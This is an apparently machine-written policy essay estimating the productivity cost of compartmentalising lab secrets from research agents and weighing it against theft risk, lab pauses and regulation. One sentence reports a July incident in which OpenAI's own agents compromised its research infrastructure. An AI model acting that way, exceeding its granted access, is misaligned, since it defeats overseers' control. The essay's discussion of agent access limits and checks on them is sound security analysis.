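*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research is automated, how fast the field advances and how well people oversee the work. Several would reveal productivity losses from secrecy that a trial of short tasks misses, although the metrics weren't designed for that purpose.

One metric is how researchers divide their time between activities such as writing code and reviewing AI output, which software can track. If people spent more time answering other teams' agents after the lab introduced compartments, that would be lost productivity even if the agents succeeded just as often. Another metric is how serious the defects are in random samples of AI-generated code, analyses and monitoring logs, and how long people take to find them. This could reveal a mistake weeks after the task was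 counted as a success in the trial.

Chan and colleagues also suggest measuring how much less compute a lab needs each year to reach the same performance. This tracks research progress more closely than a count of completed tasks does, but better data or larger training runs can change it too, so a lab couldn't easily tell how much of a slowdown compartments caused.

They also recommend listing which actions agents may take and what approval each needs. A lab could add to this list what agents may read. They warn that documented permissions may not match actual practice, for example if managers grant exceptions easily. A trial might then find that compartments barely reduce productivity only because the agents could still get into them.

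Staff surveys are easier but less reliable. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. A lab could ask a similar question about access to other teams' code. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic survey about the use of its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

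OpenAI and Anthropic both publish some measures of automated research, but neither has proposed thresholds at which those measures would trigger limits, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Before an access trial, a lab should decide how large a productivity loss would make it change an access boundary. Otherwise it could find a reason to keep the boundary whatever the result.

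### A worked example

Suppose agents with full access complete 46% of their tasks, which is OpenAI's estimate for delegated tasks of two to four hours in October. Every other input in this example is invented. Let 30% of tasks need closed material, and let agents complete 10% of those without it. The overall success rate is then

0.70 × 46% + 0.30 × 10% = 35.2%

The agents complete 10.8 percentage points fewer tasks, a relative loss of about 23%.

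If brokered access fully restores half of the affected tasks, only 15% of all tasks still suffer:

0.85 × 46% + 0.15 × 10% = 40.6%

The loss is then about 12%, not counting the time people spend approving requests.

The example assumes that tasks needing closed material are no harder than the others when agents have full access, but they may well be harder. If agents with full access completed only 30% of those tasks and 46% of all tasks, closing the material would lower the overall completion rate by 6 percentage points, a relative drop of 13%.

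A trial would need about 320 tasks per group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 46% to 35.2%, and about 1,300 per group for the smaller fall to 40.6%. A large lab could probably collect enough tasks for either trial, but it would need many more to measure the loss separately for each type of task.

### From agents to the whole lab

A 23% loss in agents' output can slow research by less than 23%, because people do part of the work. Suppose a project takes ten days with full access, five for people and five for agents, and each step has to wait for the one before. If agents with restricted access produce 77% as much per day, their part takes about 6.5 days (5/0.77). The project then takes 11.5 days, which cuts research speed by about 13%.

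The general formula for the new speed, relative to the old one, is

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Here a is the agents' share of the original working time, and k is their output relative to full access. The formula is a form of Amdahl's Law, which describes how much faster a computer program runs when only part of it speeds up. Liang applies it to people working with AI agents. The law limits gains much more than losses. If agents account for half the original working time, making them infinitely fast would only double the lab's speed, but cutting their output to a tenth would reduce the lab to 18% of its full-access speed.

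The formula assumes that people and agents never work at the same time, and that people spend no more time on their own part than before. It also treats a 23% lower success rate as 23% less output, as if agents could make up for each failure by completing another equally useful task. The real loss could be larger if no such task is available, or smaller if people took over some of the failed tasks or if experiments mostly waited for chips anyway.

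Nobody appears to have measured *a* directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, meaning that it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. If *a* were 26%, the slowdown would be about 7%. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day in October. Counting running time alone would put *a* at about 85% and the slowdown at about 20%. But the Anthropic figure leaves out work where Claude only helps, and the OpenAI figure counts agents that run at the same time, so *a* probably lies between the two.

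Doing 13% less research may slow progress by less than 13%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models progress as depending on research output raised to a power, λ, which is below 1 when parallel efforts duplicate each other. If λ were 0.5, the lab's progress would slow by about 7% (1 − 0.87^0.5). Compartments would probably increase duplication, though, because teams couldn't see each other's experiments.

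A slowdown can also compound. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models a feedback loop in which better AI systems speed up the research that improves them. A lab that falls behind this year would then have weaker agents for next year's research. But a rival with a stolen technique would benefit from the same feedback, so a theft would also do more harm.

### Setting the slowdown against a theft

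A slowdown of 13% costs the lab about 1.6 months of progress a year. Suppose a theft would erase a six-month lead. On the eight-month trend described earlier, that lead is worth a factor of about 1.7 in compute (2^(6/8)). If compartments cut the yearly probability of a theft by d, they break even when

d × 6 months = 0.13 × 12 months

This gives d = 0.26, or 26 percentage points. If the yearly risk of such a theft is below 26%, compartments this costly aren't worthwhile even if they prevent every theft.

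The table varies the share of tasks that need closed material and the lead that a theft would erase. The last three columns show by how many percentage points the compartments must lower the yearly probability of a theft.

| Tasks needing closed material | Slowdown | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 30% | 13% | 52 | 26 | 13 |
| 60% | 31% | Cannot break even | 62 | 31 |

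The lab can partly control the share of tasks affected, because it decides where to draw the boundaries. With a six-month lead at stake, a compartment that affects 10% of tasks has to prevent less than a third as much theft to break even as one that affects 30%. Brokered access also helps, cutting the slowdown in the worked example to about 6.4% and the break-even point to about 13 percentage points.

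The value of the lead is harder to estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", but didn't say by how much. The lead's value also depends on who the thief is. For example, a rival that would have found the technique two months later gains only two months.

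Compartments can also be worth the slowdown without making theft less likely, if they limit what a thief gets. Suppose the yearly chance of a theft stays at 40%, but a thief now reaches one compartment instead of everything and erases two months of the lab's lead instead of six. On average, the lab saves 0.4 × (6 − 2) = 1.6 months of lead a year, about as much as it loses to the slowdown.

These figures measure only the lab's own lead. If a thief used the stolen technique to build a dangerous model, other people would bear much of the harm. A lab that ignored this harm would protect its secrets too little, even if it estimated every input correctly.

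## Will labs accept the cost?

Labs will probably accept compartments around a few of their most valuable techniques, and some have already built them. But no lab appears to have announced that it will close large parts of its code, experiment history and internal discussions to its own research agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays to their work in 2026, so they are willing to slow down somewhat for safety and security. But those delays were short and were not mainly meant to keep techniques secret.

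### What would a lab be giving up?

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI reports that in October the agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. OpenAI put the figure at just over $600 in mid-August, so it roughly quadrupled in two months. That fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

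None of these figures measures research output. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 workdays as "research output", but they are only running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that they amount to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents running at once. An agent that works for eight hours and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. The spending figures also count failed work the same as successful work.

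The success rate comes closer to measuring output, but it covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give agents, and the mix of those tasks changed between March and October. Suppose agents always complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rose from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% even if the agents didn't improve. This example is extreme, and stronger models probably explain part of the actual rise, but OpenAI's figures don't show how much.

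Even a real doubling in success wouldn't double the pace of research. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. The supply of chips is another limit. In August, high-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

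METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence that agents speed up research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the gain may not extend to research with vaguer goals. But a lab's managers will decide on the evidence they have, and if they believe agents have nearly doubled the lab's rate of progress, they will be reluctant to make those agents less useful.

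### Why labs might refuse

Competition is probably the main obstacle. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" on safety. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is describing pressures on his own company. He writes in a later essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

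The compartments in the earlier worked example slowed research by 13%, or about 1.6 months a year. Within two years, a lab with those compartments could lose its whole lead over a rival without them.

Some people at the labs also think speed makes the world safer. Kahn quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is "the need to build defensive systems". Anyone who accepts this argument will see slower research as a security risk, which makes compartments harder to justify on security grounds.

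Labs have also come to rely on agents with broad access. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex, and that the median researcher generated more than 50 times as much output with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. In Mohammadi's experiments, more processing didn't recover the missing facts, so extra spending wouldn't necessarily make up for lost access. But much of the use at OpenAI may be for self-contained work that needs no secret files.

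A lab also loses all the productivity that secrecy takes away, but it shares the benefit with people outside the lab, whom a theft could harm too. The benefit is harder to see than the loss, because researchers notice immediately when an agent can't open a file, but nobody sees the thefts that secrecy prevents.

Finally, a lab might decide that its secrets will leak anyway. The experts RAND consulted thought that spying through people was highly feasible for attackers at every level, and RAND warns that technical controls alone can't stop employees from revealing secrets in casual conversations or conference talks. Staff who join a competitor also take what they remember with them.

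This argument is weaker than the one about competition. People remember only part of what they have read, whereas a compromised agent with broad access could copy thousands of files. Compartments also reduce how much each departing employee knows, though a researcher could still take a compact idea to a rival.

### Why they might accept

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that leaked secrets could eliminate leads that took "years and billions of dollars" to establish. They think many developers have probably adopted the first two security levels already. They consider the third level, which has formal access lists, within the range of what security-conscious defence contractors already do.

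Labs have also accepted some compartments voluntarily. OpenAI has information tents and separate repositories for sensitive work, and Meta keeps most of its staff out of one laboratory. The labs designed these arrangements mainly for people, but they could extend them to agents by giving each agent no wider permissions than the person using it.

Recent incidents, such as the one in July when OpenAI's own agents compromised its research infrastructure, give labs more reason to restrict their agents. A manager who has dealt with an incident like that may be more willing to accept delays, at least for a while.

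Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, and calls this a "race to the top". When new recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

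This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and the strategy may work less well for compartments. Job candidates and customers can't easily see whether a lab's agents follow a need-to-know rule. Candidates may even prefer a lab where they and their agents can read everything. Customers have more reason to care about the safety of their own data than about who can read the lab's training recipe.

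Controls that slow research less could do more to win labs' acceptance. In the worked example, brokered access roughly halved the slowdown. A lab could accept the smaller slowdown much more easily, but it would first have to build the intermediary and trust it with the secrets.

### What did RAND's experts disagree about?

The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether its benefits justified the expense in a particular organisation. RAND calls the measures that greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture "highly controversial", but doesn't report how many experts took each side.

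The experts' professional backgrounds explained some of their disagreement about physical security. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded facilities were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential against state attackers. Each group may have been judging by the attackers it knew best.

A general argument for or against compartments won't settle a dispute about particular organisations. Two sensible managers could easily disagree about whether compartments would cut the yearly chance of a theft by the 26 percentage points needed in the worked example.

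The experts' views of the lost productivity may also be out of date. RAND held its workshop in May 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents were running for longer than its staff worked, and the experts were mainly judging how compartments would affect people. An expert who thought the loss acceptable then might not think so now, although the risk from agents that can read everything has also grown.

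### The delays that labs accepted

After OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had been public for only 11 days, after a share offering that raised $81 billion, so it had new investors to answer to. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to projects such as alignment.

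Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Share prices move for many reasons, but a large fall would have made other labs less likely to follow.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", given how close the leading companies are. Lifland (2026) estimates a much smaller effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, suggests that the delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

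The two assessments are compatible. Anthropic's research continued while the training run was on hold, so the company could still develop better methods to use in January. A six-week delay to one model may therefore matter a lot to Anthropic's sales but barely affect the overall pace of AI. Broad compartments, by contrast, would slow the research itself rather than postpone any particular model by a fixed amount.

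Anthropic also agreed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The company describes this as an experiment, in a passage that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants the company to stop the race altogether.

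Of these decisions, the 14-day wait is the most like a restriction on research agents, because it deliberately makes researchers use a less capable tool. But they lose only the difference between the new model and the previous one. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every three months, and agents running the older model got 10% less done, the wait would apply to about 15% of the year. It would reduce the agents' output by about 1.5%, compared with 23% for compartments in the worked example.

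Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the delay to superintelligence at 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent support for Lifland's. They attribute the small effect to researchers continuing to work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

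The table compares these decisions with the compartments in the worked example.

| Restriction | Main purpose | How long it lasts | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Containment | About 25 days in total | No published estimate of research lost |
| Anthropic's training delay | Security of model weights, and alignment | At least six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
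| Anthropic's waiting period | Slowing AI's improvement of itself | 14 days per frontier model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, if Anthropic keeps the wait throughout |
| Broad compartments | Secrecy | Possibly years | Research about 13% slower, using mostly invented inputs |

### Do pauses predict compartments?

A lab that accepts a short pause may still refuse a need-to-know rule for its agents, because the rule could last for years and would slow research more as agents took on more of the work. Managers can also get credit for announcing a pause, but few outsiders would notice a need-to-know rule.

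The purposes differ too. Anthropic said it delayed training mainly to improve alignment and the security "guarding its model weights". A lab can protect its weights without hiding much from its researchers' agents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that adopts level 4 protection for its weights but only level 2 for its insights. Anthropic's decision is consistent with that choice, and doesn't show that the company would accept level 4 for both.

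Still, some temporary measures have lasting effects. A lab that has already paid for isolated environments and monitoring, as OpenAI has, could add compartments for less money than a lab starting from nothing. Staff who have learned to work under the new rules may also object less to further rules.

At the higher levels, labs need time as well as willingness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that secure buildings, staff screening and supplier checks take a long time to prepare, and that the facilities for level 5 can take years. A lab that waits for a serious theft before it starts preparing may be unable to get the protection when it wants it. Spending early on these preparations would be better evidence of a lab's intentions than another pause.

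### Do any rules require it?

The White House accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor could ask how a company protects its training techniques, but the accord doesn't appear to require any particular protection.

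California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they secure the weights of unreleased models. New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect in 2027. None of the three laws appears to require labs to protect their algorithmic insights.

The main proposals in Congress don't appear to fill that gap. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three of them, none of which has become law. They would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

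Lawmakers may focus on weights partly because weights are easier to define than insights. An inspector can check where a weights file is and who can copy it. A rule on insights would have to specify which techniques count as secret, and the lab would know much more about that than the regulator. A lab that disliked the rule could therefore classify very few techniques as secret.

### Would a common rule help?

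If every leading US lab had to slow down by the same amount, none of them would fall behind the others. The labs already want a shared slowdown in AI development. In September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down, two days after Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, opposed the idea (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*). More than 1,100 AI workers have also asked the US government to help pace development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. Pachocki wants the labs' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors to enforce them.

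Amodei's proposals suggest that a company might accept a much longer delay if its rivals had to accept it too. He committed Anthropic to wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, but proposed a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. Part of the difference may instead reflect caution about an untested rule, since he describes the 14-day wait as a first small step.

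A US rule wouldn't bind Chinese labs. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every US lab lost 1.6 months a year and Chinese labs kept their current pace, that lead would last roughly four to seven and a half years. It might last longer, because compartments would make it harder for Chinese labs to steal techniques. Other things will probably change too, but on this estimate, competition with China seems a weaker reason to refuse compartments than competition between US labs.

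A common rule would also affect labs unequally. The leading lab has the most to lose from theft, while labs that are behind have fewer secrets worth stealing and more need for speed. Trailing labs would therefore have good reason to oppose the rule, or to ask for one that covers only model weights.

A condition on training could be more effective than a separate secrecy law. According to Ortutay, Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. If regulators counted protecting insights as part of security, a lab would have to build compartments before it could train its next model, and refusing to build them would delay the lab more than complying.

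Someone would have to check that the compartments were real. Amodei proposes evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. They could test whether an agent outside a compartment can read anything inside it. But an evaluator who inspects every compartment could learn secrets from all of them, which RAND's strictest security level is meant to prevent even among a lab's own staff.
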